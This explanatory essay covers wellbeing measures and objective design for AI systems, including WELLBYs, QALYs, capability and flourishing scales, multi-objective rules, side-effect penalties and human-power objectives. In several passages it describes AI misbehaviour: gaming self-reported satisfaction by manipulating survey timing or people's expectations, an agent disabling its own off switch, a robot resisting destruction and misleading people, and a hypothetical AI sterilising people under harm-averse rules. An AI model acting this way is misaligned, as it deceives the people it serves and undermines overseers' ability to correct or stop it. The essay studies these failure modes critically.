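Even if the steps on a life satisfaction scale are equal in size, they may not be equally valuable. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) challenges the WELLBY, which counts every step the same. Layard and Oparina asked 2,068 British adults how important it is to raise someone's satisfaction by one point from different starting levels. With the step from 2 to 3 fixed at 100, the median answer for the step from 9 to 10 was 49. By that standard, option Y would be worth about twice as much if the lonely people started at 2 as if they started at 9.

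The exact ratio is very uncertain. About a fifth of respondents said the questions made no sense to them at all, and this group gave no extra weight to people with low scores. Layard and Oparina also report that a study by Cooper and colleagues, which used gambles, found a much stronger preference for helping the least satisfied. In that study, raising someone from 8 to 10 was worth only about 2 to 13% as much as raising someone from 2 to 4, compared with over 50% in Layard and Oparina's.

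### Adaptation, and who should judge a disability

People's satisfaction often recovers after a bad event. In a 1978 study, Philip Brickman and colleagues compared lottery winners, people paralysed in accidents and a control group. The accident victims were clearly less happy than the control group, although writers often cite the study as proof that people adapt to anything. Later studies that followed people for years found that satisfaction tends to recover after the death of a spouse, but much less after the loss of a job.

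Satisfaction scores can recover for several reasons. A man who has lost the use of his legs may have found new work and new friends, so his life has actually improved since the accident. He may feel the same as before but have changed what he means by a 7. Or he may have learned to expect little, like the widows in Sen's example who did not complain about their health. An objective based on satisfaction scores treats all three as equally good.

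Adaptation also makes it hard to decide whose judgement should set the health weights. The public usually gives disabilities lower weights than disabled people do. Members of the public, like most of the hospital patients who compared conditions with death, are usually judging something they have not experienced. People with the condition know what it is like, but their answers may reflect lower expectations. Health services have mostly used the public's judgements, partly because the public pays.

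Suppose the public gives life with a disability a weight of 0.6, and people who have the disability give it 0.85. With the public's weight, curing one person for ten years is worth 10 × 0.4 = 4 QALYs, and keeping a person with the disability alive for ten more years is worth 6. With the second weight, the cure is worth 1.5 and the extra years 8.5. Using disabled people's own ratings therefore raises the value of life-saving treatment for them, but makes it harder to justify spending on relieving their condition.

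Both choices have led to disputes. In 2010 the US Congress barred Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers, largely because of concern that QALYs undervalue disabled people's lives. The Global Burden of Disease study, which publishes estimates of DALYs, originally had health experts set its weights. When it switched to surveys of the public, the weight for blindness fell from about 0.6 to about 0.2. The surveys also asked a different question, about who is healthier, so the fall may not mean that the public considered blindness a smaller misfortune than the experts did.

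### What people are able to do and be

Sen responded to adaptation by looking at people's capabilities, meaning their real opportunities to do things, whether or not they are content. A person who is fasting and a person who is starving may eat equally little, but only the person fasting could choose to eat. Nussbaum listed ten central capabilities, including bodily health, friendship, play and control over one's surroundings, and argued that every government should guarantee a minimum of each.

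The best-known official measure that grew out of this idea is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and average income for each country. It is simple to calculate but gives almost no information about a particular person's options. ICECAP, a family of questionnaires from health economists in Britain, is more personal. In the adult version, people rate how far they are able to have stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment, choosing from four levels for each. Weights from a public survey turn the answers into a score from 0 (no capability) to 1 (full capability). Official guidance in England and the Netherlands includes ICECAP among the measures for evaluating social care.

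The woman with cancer would probably score higher on ICECAP at home than on the ward, because she could be close to her family and make her own decisions. Option Y would probably help with attachment too, though its one-point rise in satisfaction cannot be converted into an ICECAP score. The main weakness is that researchers cannot observe options people never take up, so they rely on what people believe they could do. A woman who has never thought of leaving her village may report more freedom than she has. Capability scores also don't measure how people feel, so someone with plenty of options can score well and still be miserable.

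### Scales with many dimensions

Flourishing scales try to measure most of these things together. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele's version covers happiness and life satisfaction, physical and mental health, purpose, character, relationships, and financial security. People answer two questions on each area from 0 to 10, and researchers average the answers. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen explain in *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) that the first five areas are ends in themselves, while financial security is a means of sustaining them.

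The Global Flourishing Study uses these questions to follow more than 200,000 people in 22 countries. In its first results, Indonesia had the highest average and Japan the lowest. The gap may partly reflect how people in different cultures answer surveys, since modest respondents avoid the top of a scale. *Positive Alignment* draws on the study to argue that what makes a good life varies with culture and circumstances, although some patterns, such as the importance of social ties, are common across them.

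Few governments use a flourishing scale to judge spending. Many instead publish a set of separate figures, such as the British Office for National Statistics dashboard, which includes life satisfaction.

A longer list of questions misses less, but some of them are hard for anyone to answer about themselves. Another questionnaire, the Flourishing Scale (reprinted in *Evaluating Psychological Safety of Large Language Models*, 2022), includes the statement "I am a good person and live a good life", and a cruel person who thinks well of himself would strongly agree with it. Averaging the scores can also hide a loss of friends when income rises, depending on the weights. Ruan and colleagues want safeguards against this and do not consider their own framework ready to serve as an AI system's reward function.

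### Which measures could a system game?

If an AI system cannot easily improve people's lives, it may be easier for it to change how they answer questions about their lives. Every self-reported measure has this risk, including satisfaction, mood, ICECAP and flourishing scales. QALYs are partly protected because the public sets the weights, but patients still fill in the questionnaire, and a chatbot could persuade them to call severe pain moderate. Deaths and incomes are much harder to change by talking to someone.

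People's ratings of their own lives can shift for trivial reasons. The economist Angus Deaton found that when a large American poll asked about politics first, people rated their lives lower, by almost as much as if they had lost their jobs. An AI system that chose when and how to ask could presumably raise the ratings without anyone lying. It could ask on sunny weekends or just after a compliment. It could also lower people's standards by reminding them every day of those who are worse off, until a life they would have rated 5 feels like an 8.

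Whether a method counts as cheating can depend on the theory of wellbeing. If a system keeps a lonely man entertained all day and his mood really improves, a hedonist would have little objection, but a desire theorist would object if the man wanted friends.

A system can also raise average satisfaction in a survey by changing who answers. The average rises if unhappy people drop out or die. If the neutral point is 2, the total number of WELLBYs also rises when someone who would have lived at a satisfaction of 1 dies instead.

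Having an independent team run the survey would prevent the system from choosing the questions, timing or sample, but not from lowering people's expectations beforehand. Comparing answers with behaviour might help. Kaiser and Lepinteur cite evidence that people who report low satisfaction with their jobs or homes are more likely to leave them later. If a system raised employees' reported satisfaction but they kept resigning at the same rate, we could reasonably suspect that it had changed their answers without improving their jobs.

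## How should several measures be combined into one objective?

An employer who compares reported job satisfaction with resignations may find that the two measures support different decisions. Most proposals for measuring wellbeing use more than two measures. A system that acts on them needs a rule for combining the scores into one decision, and that rule can affect the decision as much as the scores do.

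Suppose an AI assistant is helping a woman choose between two jobs. It predicts how she would score from 0 to 10 on health, income and friendships in each. Job A, in a distant city, would give her 9 for health, 9 for income and 1 for friendships. Job B, near home, would give her 6 for all three.

| Rule | Job A | Job B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 19 | 18 | A |
| Sum of square roots | 7 | 7.3 | B |
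| Product | 81 | 216 | B |
| Worst score (maximin) | 1 | 6 | B |
| Floor of 3 for every score | Fails | Passes | B |
| Strict priority, health first | 9 | 6 | A |
| Strict priority, friendships first | 1 | 6 | B |
| Keep every unbeaten option | Kept | Kept | She chooses |

### What each rule does

A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight before adding. With equal weights, friendships get 33.3% of the total weight and job A wins. If they get more than 37.5%, job B wins. Driverless cars commonly choose their path with a weighted sum of scores for safety, comfort, progress and energy use. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) says that engineers set these weights by trying them out in test scenarios, and that nobody claims the resulting weights are a defensible ethical judgement about who should bear which risks.

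Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) stress in *Scalar reward is not enough* that some balanced options cannot get the top score under any weights. Suppose two more jobs were available, scoring (9, 1, 9) and (1, 9, 9). The three lopsided jobs average 6.33 on each dimension, so at least one of them scores 6.33 or more under any weights. Job B always scores 6, so it can never get the top score, even though no other job matches it on all three dimensions.

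The product and the sum of square roots are concave rules, meaning that each extra point on a dimension adds less than the one before. Ranking by the product is the same as ranking by the sum of the logarithms, so raising friendships from 1 to 2 counts as much as raising them from 3 to 6. The product also gives the same ranking if someone scores friendships out of 100 instead of 10, whereas a plain sum may not. But the product needs a meaningful zero, because a single score of 0 makes the whole product 0, and two negative scores multiply to a positive one. The disputed neutral point of life satisfaction would therefore matter even more under a product than under a plain sum.

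A floor protects a dimension only up to the floor. If job A's friendship score rose from 1 to 3, job A would pass, and a designer who then chose the passing job with the highest total would pick it by 21 to 18. Under strict priority, such as putting survival first, the lower priorities hardly ever affect the choice. Maximin uses only the worst score, so it ranks (6, 6, 6) above (5.9, 10, 10).

Designers can also leave the choice among unbeaten options to people. An option is unbeaten, or Pareto-optimal, if no other option improves one dimension without worsening another. A job scoring (6, 6, 5) drops out because job B beats it, but A and B both stay. Wang describes a study of how far donated livers should travel, in which Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of allocation policies. They compared the policies on total deaths, transport distances and regional differences in access, discarded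 those that others beat, and left policymakers to choose among the rest.

This works for a policy that a committee can debate for months, but a self-driving car has to choose its path many times on every trip. The unbeaten set can also be very large when there are many dimensions. If scores were random and independent, one of two options would beat the other on every dimension 25% of the time with three dimensions, but only 0.2% of the time with ten. Wang adds that the set includes options that are easy to compare, such as preventing a genocide and eating a piece of cake, which are both unbeaten if one of the dimensions is cake.

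Software may help people search such a set. *ParetoChat* (2026) lets them explore trade-offs in conversation with a language model. The instructions for each of its simulated users include a hidden function that scores every option. Tests with these users can show whether the tool finds what someone already prefers, but many people facing a hard choice have not yet formed such complete preferences.

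### The same rules for different people

The scores (9, 9, 1) could also describe the wellbeing of three people. Utilitarians add up wellbeing, so they would choose A. Prioritarians think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, so they use a concave function and would choose B unless the function is nearly straight. Maximin, associated with John Rawls, also selects B.

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, present these rules as one family. In its usual form, the formula is

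score = (u₁^(1−α) + u₂^(1−α) + …) / (1 − α),

where each u is one person's wellbeing and α measures aversion to inequality. When α is 0 this is the sum, near 1 it gives the same ranking as the product, and as α grows without limit it approaches maximin. In our example, A wins only when α is below about 0.2. The British Treasury's extra weight for poorer households follows the same formula, applied to income, with α at 1.3.

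The arithmetic is the same whether the scores belong to one person or to three, but the moral question is different. A woman who takes job A will be lonely, but she also gets the health and income, and she can decide whether the trade is worth it. If the scores belong to three people, the person with the 1 gets nothing in return for the others' 9s. Rawls objected that utilitarianism treats a society as if it were a single person. A designer could therefore reasonably add up the scores within each person's life, then combine the results across people with a rule that gives more protection to the worst-off.

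Rawls and Harsanyi both asked what people would choose if they did not know which place in society they would occupy. Harsanyi thought they should maximise their expected wellbeing, which is 6.33 in A and 6 in B. Rawls thought they should make the worst place as good as possible.

Harsanyi also proved in 1955 that a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities if each person and the group maximise expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. The second assumption is the more questionable one. For example, two people could each get a utility of 5, or a coin toss could decide which of them gets 10 and which gets 0. Each person's expected utility is 5 either way, so under Harsanyi's assumption the group must be indifferent. A prioritarian would prefer to avoid the coin toss because it guarantees that one person ends up with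 0. The theorem also doesn't determine what the weights should be.

Moore and colleagues tested whether adding or multiplying the benefits to each group better matches people's intuitions. They asked online participants to choose the "best compromise" among three health proposals affecting three equal groups. In one case, a proposal cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the others, while another cut it by $51 for everyone. The first proposal has the larger sum, but the second has the larger product. When the two rules favored different proposals, participants strongly preferred the one with the larger product. The rules gave different results in about 17% of randomly generated cases.

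The word "compromise" may have pushed people towards even splits, and maximin would also choose the $51 proposal. But earlier experiments cited by Moore and colleagues found that people prefer the highest total to maximin, which suggests that most people's α is between those two rules. Layard and Oparina's British respondents gave less weight to raising satisfaction that was already high, which fits an α of about 0.5 and would be enough to favour B.

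### The case for several objectives

Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) argued in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* that the various ethical, legal and safety frameworks proposed for AI all require weighing factors that may conflict. *Scalar reward is not enough* developed the argument in reply to Silver and colleagues, who had suggested that maximising a single reward could produce every ability we associate with intelligence. The paper recommends multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which the system receives a separate reward for each objective.

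The main practical advantage is that a system can learn many policies in advance, each suited to a different trade-off. Overseers can pick one and switch to another if they dislike the results, often without retraining. When something goes wrong, they can also find out which objective the system sacrificed. The system can also detect when a trade-off is new to it. For example, if a parrot gets loose in an automated factory and the system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production, it can stop and ask.

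These are good reasons to keep the scores separate, but Vamplew and colleagues did not test them experimentally. They also point out that animals have several drives, such as hunger and pain, whose relative importance changes with circumstances. But the fact that evolution produced creatures with several objectives is weak evidence about how engineers should build AI systems.

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, did run experiments. They wanted a rule that gives bad scores a lot of extra weight without ignoring the good ones. Their most successful version transforms the predicted reward x for each objective and adds up the results:

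f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is positive, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise.

A gain of 3 adds about 1.4, while a loss of 3 subtracts about 19.

They tried this and three similar functions in four small simulated worlds. In two, an agent delivered bottles that it might drop. In the third, it pushed a box out of its way, and in the fourth, it walked through doors it was supposed to close behind it. Each agent received one reward for finishing the task and another for avoiding side effects, such as broken bottles. They compared the four functions with an earlier method that uses a threshold for side effects.

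After 5,000 rounds of training, all the methods did about equally well, but during training the best soft maximin function scored 5.57 in the breakable-bottle world, against 2.55 for the threshold method. The two were close in the other worlds. The soft maximin function did well when the researchers multiplied the task reward by 100. But when they multiplied the side-effect reward by 100 in the breakable-bottle world, its score fell to −4.33, below the threshold method's −0.21. A designer would therefore still have to choose the units of each reward carefully.

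The experiments do not show that several objectives are better than one, because Smith and colleagues did not include an agent that maximised a plain weighted sum. They used a weighted sum to judge the results, counting one point of side effects as 10 to 50 points of task performance, a ratio they call arbitrary. They expect that with dozens of objectives, almost any action would make at least one of them worse, so a strict maximin agent might always do nothing. They suggest that it should then ask a person.

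Language model developers mostly still train on a single score. *LEMUR* (2026) argues that a single score can mix up distinct criteria and learns a separate reward model for each, but it does this for controlling continuous movements, not for chatbots. MaxMin-RLHF applies maximin to human feedback. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes MaxMin-RLHF as a research formulation and warns that its mathematical guarantees do not carry over directly to deployed neural networks.

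### Is one number enough?

Defenders of a single reward reply that one number can describe any consistent way of choosing. This is largely true, and that number can combine many measures. Multiplying Job B's scores gives one number, 216, and taking its worst score also gives one number, 6. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to anyone whose preferences obey their four axioms, however many things that person cares about.

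Reinforcement learning requires a further condition because the system receives its reward in steps. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that a reward based only on the latest step can represent a set of preferences if and only if those preferences obey the four axioms and a fifth. Roughly, the fifth axiom requires that adding the same first step to two possible histories does not change which is better, although it may shrink the difference between them.

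Many of the rules in the table fail this test. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that if a reward depends only on the current state and action, and must rank every policy as the combined objectives would, only weighted sums work. Maximin, floors and strict priority all fail except in trivial cases. For example, a maximin agent that can gain either a point of health or a point of friendship needs to know which it has less of so far. A designer can often fix this by including the running totals in the state. A designer who only wants one particular policy to come out best, rather than a full ranking, can usually achieve that with a single reward.

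A deeper difficulty is that a floor on average scores can reverse the assistant's choice between two jobs when neither job has changed. Suppose the assistant maximises the sum, provided that the average score on each dimension is at least 3. It rejects job A and chooses B. Now suppose a coin toss will decide whether the woman gets the job she applied for or a fallback job that scores (5, 5, 5). Applying for A gives average scores of (7, 7, 3), which pass and total 17. Applying for B gives a total of 16.5, so the assistant now recommends applying for A. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that limits on averages violate the independence axiom.

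The designer could instead apply the floor to every possible outcome. The assistant would then refuse even a one-in-a-million chance of job A, however good the other outcome was, which repeats the humanoids' mistake. A large but finite penalty for falling below 3 avoids both problems and still lets the objective be a single number, but someone has to choose the size of the penalty.

The single-number reply is therefore right in principle about consistent choices, but designers still need to know which number to use. They may find it easier to write several objectives than one formula that balances them. The reply also does not apply to people whose values have no common scale.

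### Return on flourishing

The most detailed recent attempt to build such a formula for wellbeing comes from Ruan and colleagues. They score physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing, multiply each by a weight and add up the results to get F. The weights sum to 1. "Return on flourishing" is then

(change in F) / (resources invested).

For AI systems, they propose a reward of αΠ + βF, where Π is profit, engagement or output, F is flourishing, and α and β are weights (this α is unrelated to inequality). They expect β to approach 1 as AI makes goods abundant, but how much flourishing counts also depends on α and on the units of Π.

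A weighted sum would choose job A, so a separate decision rule must provide most of the protection. Under this rule, an AI project should go ahead only if its return is positive compared with what would otherwise have happened, no important dimension falls below an agreed threshold, and no affected group suffers an unacceptable loss. The result must also hold under other reasonable weights and measures, and the project must do at least as well as the feasible alternatives. Job A would fail the threshold test, and probably the test of other weights, because a small increase in the weight for friendships reverses the result.

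Ruan and colleagues illustrate the rule with an invented company that introduces AI into about 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15% and errors fall by 12%, but workers lose autonomy, financial security and meaning in their work. By ordinary business standards, this would be a success. Under their rule, the company has to redesign the project, for example by guaranteeing retraining or sharing the gains.

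The rule is more convincing than the formula, because dividing by cost can favour small projects. For example, a leaflet that adds 2 points of flourishing for £1 has a higher return than a programme that adds 300 points for £200. The dimensions also overlap, as Ruan and colleagues acknowledge, so stress that damages both physical and emotional wellbeing may count twice.

They do not justify any particular weights, which they call "not empirically calibrated". They also say that nobody has tested the framework in a field trial, and they want the people affected to help set both weights and thresholds. Health economists have at least surveyed the public to get the weights for QALYs and ICECAP. Equal weights are an assumption too, even though they look neutral. The Flourishing AI Benchmark, which scores chatbots' answers on seven dimensions, takes the geometric mean (the seventh root of the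 product) so that a high score on one dimension cannot easily make up for a low score on another. The rule is sensible, but it still gives faith and financial stability equal weight.

### Is the list complete?

Adding a dimension to an objective helps because the system can no longer sacrifice that dimension without lowering its score, as it can with any attribute the objective omits. Ruan and colleagues call their list "foundational rather than exhaustive" and expect others to extend it. But high scores on every listed dimension do not show that the list is complete.

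Suppose the assistant had left out control over one's own time, on which job A scores 5 and job B scores 0. Once this measure is added, job A wins under the product by 405 to 0, under maximin by 1 to 0 and under the sum by 24 to 18. A floor of 3 rules out both jobs. The protective rules had favoured B only because the list omitted a measure on which B scores 0.

The assistant could not have discovered the omission from the original six scores alone. It might have done so by asking the woman what worried her about job B, or by learning that people in similar jobs kept resigning for a reason none of its scores measured.

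## Can limits and open options replace a definition of wellbeing?

A designer who suspects that an objective leaves something out can restrict what the system does instead of trying to complete the objective. The simplest restriction is a constraint, a limit the system must respect no matter how much breaking it would raise its score. Other methods try to protect things nobody has named by discouraging the system from disrupting the world, or by having it keep people's options open so they can look after their own wellbeing.

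### Floors under what the objective omits

In the video feed example, the system raises revenue (A) and engagement quality (B) by cutting content diversity (C) and community wellbeing (D) from 7 to 0, and utility falls from 16 to 14.1.

Suppose the designer adds a floor of 4 for both C and D. The system still lowers each as far as it can, to 4. Together they use up 4² + 4² = 32 of the 100 that the four squares can sum to. That leaves 68 for A and B, so each of them ends at √34, or about 5.83. Utility is then 5.83 + 5.83 + 4 + 4, or about 19.7, compared with a best possible 20.

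| Floor on C | Floor on D | A and B at the end, each | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 7.07 | 14.1 |
| 4 | None | 6.48 | 17.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 6.78 | 17.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.83 | 19.7 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.74 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 16 |

The designer doesn't have to set the floors very precisely, since any level from 3 to 6 for both gives a utility of at least 18.8. Choosing the right attributes matters more. A floor of 4 on diversity alone leaves community wellbeing at 0, which is worse than a floor of only 2 on both. Enforcing a floor also requires measuring the attribute, which is hard for community wellbeing, but a rough measure may be enough because it only has to show whether wellbeing is above the floor.

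The last row of the table shows a strict version of the idea, in which the robot leaves every attribute not included in the proxy unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that any rise in the proxy then raises utility by the same amount, provided that the proxy gives the correct value to the attributes it includes. But the feed starts with all its resources in use, so a robot that cannot change C or D cannot improve anything.

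Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get a better result by combining this rule with regular updates. At each step, the designer names the attribute that would gain the most utility per unit of resources and the one that would lose the least, and the robot trades one for the other while keeping the rest unchanged. In the feed, it could first trade diversity for revenue until both are at 5, then community wellbeing for engagement quality until they are too. They proved that this procedure reaches the best possible state under their assumptions. The designer still has to know how much every attribute matters, and the robot has to avoid affecting what they call "a presumably large and unknown set of attributes".

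### Penalising side effects

If nobody can list the attributes, a system might instead measure how much it disrupts the world in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use the reward

task reward − β × (deviation from a baseline),

where β sets how much disruption matters. They give the example of an agent that has to cross a room where a vase stands on the shortest path, and another that has to make an omelette. A ban on irreversible changes would save the vase but rule out the omelette. A moderate penalty can do better, because going round the vase costs only a little time, while there is no way to make an omelette without breaking eggs.

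Relative reachability is their measure of deviation. The reachability of a state is 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and in between if getting there would take time. The deviation is the average loss of reachability across all states. If breaking the vase puts 40 of 100 states out of reach and we ignore travel time, the deviation is 0.4. An earlier measure depended only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline, so it penalised breaking one vase as heavily as breaking a hundred.

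The choice of baseline mattered a great deal in Krakovna and colleagues' simulated grid worlds. When they compared the world with its starting state, an agent in a sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible. When they compared it with a world in which the agent had never acted, an agent earned its reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put the vase back to be smashed, as it would have been in the baseline world. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoided both problems, and relative reachability then did well in all three main test worlds.

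These tests favored the method because Krakovna and colleagues chose β separately for each world, using a score that reflected what the designer really wanted. A real designer would not have that score. Doing nothing can also be a poor standard for comparison. They point out that a self-driving car that does nothing on a winding road will crash, so an agent compared with that outcome would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. By the same logic, a hospital system would not be penalized for neglecting a patient who gets worse without treatment.

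Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure disruption by goals instead of states, a method they call attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the agent a set of extra reward functions. For each one, the agent estimates how well it could do after an action and how well it could do after waiting, and the penalty is the sum of the differences. Its reward is

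task reward − λ × penalty / (total it could achieve by waiting),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The extra rewards need not resemble what people want. Turner and colleagues reasoned that most goals depend on similar things, such as working equipment and a clean floor, so an agent that keeps itself able to pursue arbitrary goals will usually stay able to pursue the right one once somebody corrects it. Just five randomly generated rewards were enough to prevent a side effect in their tests.

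The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that avoids shutdown ends up more able than one that accepts it, and a penalty for losses alone would not discourage that. The simplest version of the method still disabled its own off switch, because it looked only one step ahead and shutdown was two steps away. Too strong a penalty can also stop the agent from finishing its task. In these worlds, finishing ends the episode and with it every other ability, so success earns 1 − λ, where λ is the strength of the penalty. The agent still gains 0.33 by finishing when λ is 0.67, but when λ is above 1 it would lose by finishing, so it never finishes.

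*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a penalty on language-model agents that could grant each other favours, some of which damaged the work of an absent team. The penalty cut the share of these "trap" favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also granted fewer favours overall, 70.5% instead of 77.5%. An automatic check that reported downstream errors seemed to help agents grant favours more safely. The penalty targeted a harm the researchers had named in advance, so it is closer to a soft floor than to a general measure of disruption.

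Side-effect penalties also capture very little of wellbeing. An agent incurs no penalty for leaving a lonely man as lonely as it found him. And the two measures track what the agent can still do, which may differ from what people can still do. For example, a robot that can open any door keeps all its own options when it locks people in.

### Settling for less than the best score

Another approach is to limit how hard the system searches. A satisficer accepts any option whose score meets a threshold, but that option need not be a mild one. If the feed's system accepted any state where A + B is at least 10, it could stop at (5, 5, 5, 5), where utility is 20. It could also stop at (10, 0, 0, 0), where utility is 10, lower than if it had maximised the proxy.

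Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2016. It takes a range of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by the proxy, and picks at random from the top fraction, q. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the original range. If the route planner with a mapping error in one route in ten thousand picks at random from the top 1% of a million routes, instead of taking the best, it has 10,000 candidates. At most about 100 of them have errors, so the chance of choosing a bad one is at most about 1%.

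That guarantee depends on how safe the ordinary actions are. If one in ten thousand of them would kill somebody, the quantilizer could take a fatal action up to 1% of the time, which is far too often for a system that makes thousands of decisions. A larger q lowers the risk but brings the system closer to doing what people already do, so designers have to find a middle setting, as in Goldilocks' Law. Krakovna and colleagues note that quantilizers can help prevent side effects but provide no way to measure them.

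### Moral rules against harm

Designers could also try to make AI safe without defining a good life by giving it moral rules. Deontological theories say that people have duties, such as not to kill or lie, that do not rest mainly on consequences. *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D'Alessandro, 2024) argues that such duties could make a powerful system less safe, even though many of them forbid harm.

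Strict rules can forbid killing one innocent person even to save a million, which few people accept. Many deontologists therefore hold that reasons against causing harm are much stronger, but not infinitely stronger, than reasons to provide an equal benefit. D'Alessandro applies this asymmetry to having children. Creating a person causes all the pain and pleasure in that person's life. If causing harm is permissible only when the benefits are dramatically greater, and the pleasures of a typical life are not dramatically greater than its pains, then having children is wrong. Suppose a life contains 60 units of good and 20 of bad. Creating it is permissible if harms count double, because 60 is more than 40, but wrong if they count ten times as much, because 60 is less than 200.

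A system that accepted this conclusion might just refuse to help anyone have children, but D'Alessandro describes two worse possibilities. The system might expect people to use it to create vast numbers of new lives, for example by settling other planets, and so disable or sterilise people now to prevent its own future wrongdoing. If its rules forbade that, it might persuade people to stop having children. Persuasion breaks few moral rules, and a superhumanly persuasive system might need to convince only a small group of leaders.

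Other versions of deontology have similar problems. Theories that forbid imposing serious harm without consent may count against having children, since nobody consents to being born. Some philosophers deny that many deaths are worse than one, and one of their proposals is to choose whom to save by a lottery weighted by the number of people in each group. D'Alessandro calculates that if the choice were between human extinction and losing half of humanity, this lottery would have a one-in-three chance of selecting extinction.

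The obvious reply is to add absolute bans to the theory, such as "never kill people". D'Alessandro answers that almost any act has some chance of killing someone, so a ban on all risk would leave the system unable to act. A ban on risks above a threshold avoids this, but it does not tell the system what to do when every option is above the threshold. A system that must choose between a thousand deaths and extinction should not be indifferent. The gap is serious but seems fixable in principle, since the rule could require the least harmful option whenever every option breaks the ban. D'Alessandro claims that nobody has a widely accepted way to fix it.

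Deontologists have a reply to a related argument by Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill. That argument concludes that people should do as little as possible, because even a trip to the shops can change who is conceived and so cause all the harms in those people's lives. D'Alessandro endorses Charlotte Unruh's answer that if an act does not raise anyone's risk of harm in advance, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. A deontologist could try a similar answer on having children, but there is no prior risk to compare with, because the child did not exist.

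Safety also depends on whether a system would question its rules when they lead to an extreme conclusion. D'Alessandro observes that most people would take their moral theory's endorsement of extinction as evidence against the theory, and thinks we cannot count on an AI to do the same. He shows that harm-averse principles do not guarantee safety, but he does not estimate how likely a real system is to follow one theory to that conclusion. He accepts that such principles may be useful in narrower systems, such as a chatbot that should not deceive people.

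### Making people more powerful

The side-effect penalties protect the agent's options, but a designer could protect people's options directly. This approach defines human power as people's ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes they might want. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) turns human power into an objective for a robot that never tries to guess anyone's actual goals.

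The robot begins with a set of goals a person might have, such as being in the garden at noon. For each goal, it estimates the probability, V, that the person would reach it if they tried, allowing for their mistakes and for how other people behave. It then adds up the squares:

X = V₁² + V₂² + V₃² + …

The person's power is log₂ X, measured in bits. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has X = 2, or 1 bit. Someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has X = 4 × (½)² = 1, or 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities makes the robot averse to risk, since without the squares both people would score 1 bit.

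Next, the robot combines people. With the settings that Heitzig and Potham used, its reward at each moment is

−(1/X₁ + 1/X₂ + …)^1.1,

with one term for each person. This makes it averse to inequality. If two people have ten options each, the sum is 0.2. Taking an option from one of them raises it unless the other gets at least two more. Taking a person's last real choice, which lowers X from 2 to 1, raises that person's term from 0.5 to 1. No gain to one other person who also had X = 2 can make up for this, because that person's term can fall by at most 0.5. The exponent of 1.1 adds a mild preference for power that stays steady over time.

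Finally, the robot adds up expected future rewards, counting later ones slightly less. It chooses better actions more often but doesn't always choose the best one, because Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some aspects of power that full maximisation could damage.

The protection for a person's last choice is weaker than it looks. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a similar objective from a list of axioms and shows that the protection depends on a parameter ξ, which was 1 in the earlier version. If everyone starts with 1 bit, no gains to k others can justify taking one person's last bit as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1. With ξ at 1, this covers gains to only one other person, so large enough gains to two others can justify taking it. Protecting the person against gains to a million others would require ξ to be about 20.

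Heitzig and Potham credit Sen's capability approach as the inspiration for their 2026 paper. Like Sen, they count what people could do whether or not they do it, so their measure does not fall when someone fasts by choice. They count any goal a person might have, which avoids Nussbaum's problem of deciding which capabilities belong on a list. It also prevents the robot from raising its score by lowering people's expectations, as a system that maximises life satisfaction could.

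Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 objective in a small grid world with one robot and one simulated person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, although nobody had told it where the person wanted to go. This shows that helpful behaviour can emerge without a stated goal. The experiment did not test the objective's aversion to inequality, which would require at least two people.

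Other predictions come from analysing the equations. A robot that serves someone who errs 10% of the time would ask for one confirmation before acting on an order. It would make binding promises, since people can plan better when they know how it will react. It would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroys it, because destruction would permanently remove its help. It might also mislead people about one another's behaviour if false beliefs helped them to coordinate. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether to call these last effects undesirable, because they occur only when they increase human power as the robot measures it. This defence is weak if the measure is wrong, and people who want to destroy a robot will often think something is wrong with it.

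### Helping one person at another's expense

Earlier assistants used a measure called empowerment, which is roughly how much a person's actions determine what happens next. If four buttons reliably open four different rooms, the person has 2 bits of empowerment. If the buttons do nothing, the person has none. Heitzig and Potham report that Du and colleagues approximated empowerment in 2020 by the spread of places a person would reach by moving at random, and that Myers and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate it in 2024. Heitzig and Potham argue that these assistants would create as many options as possible and have no reason to ask for confirmation, because the measure ignores human error.

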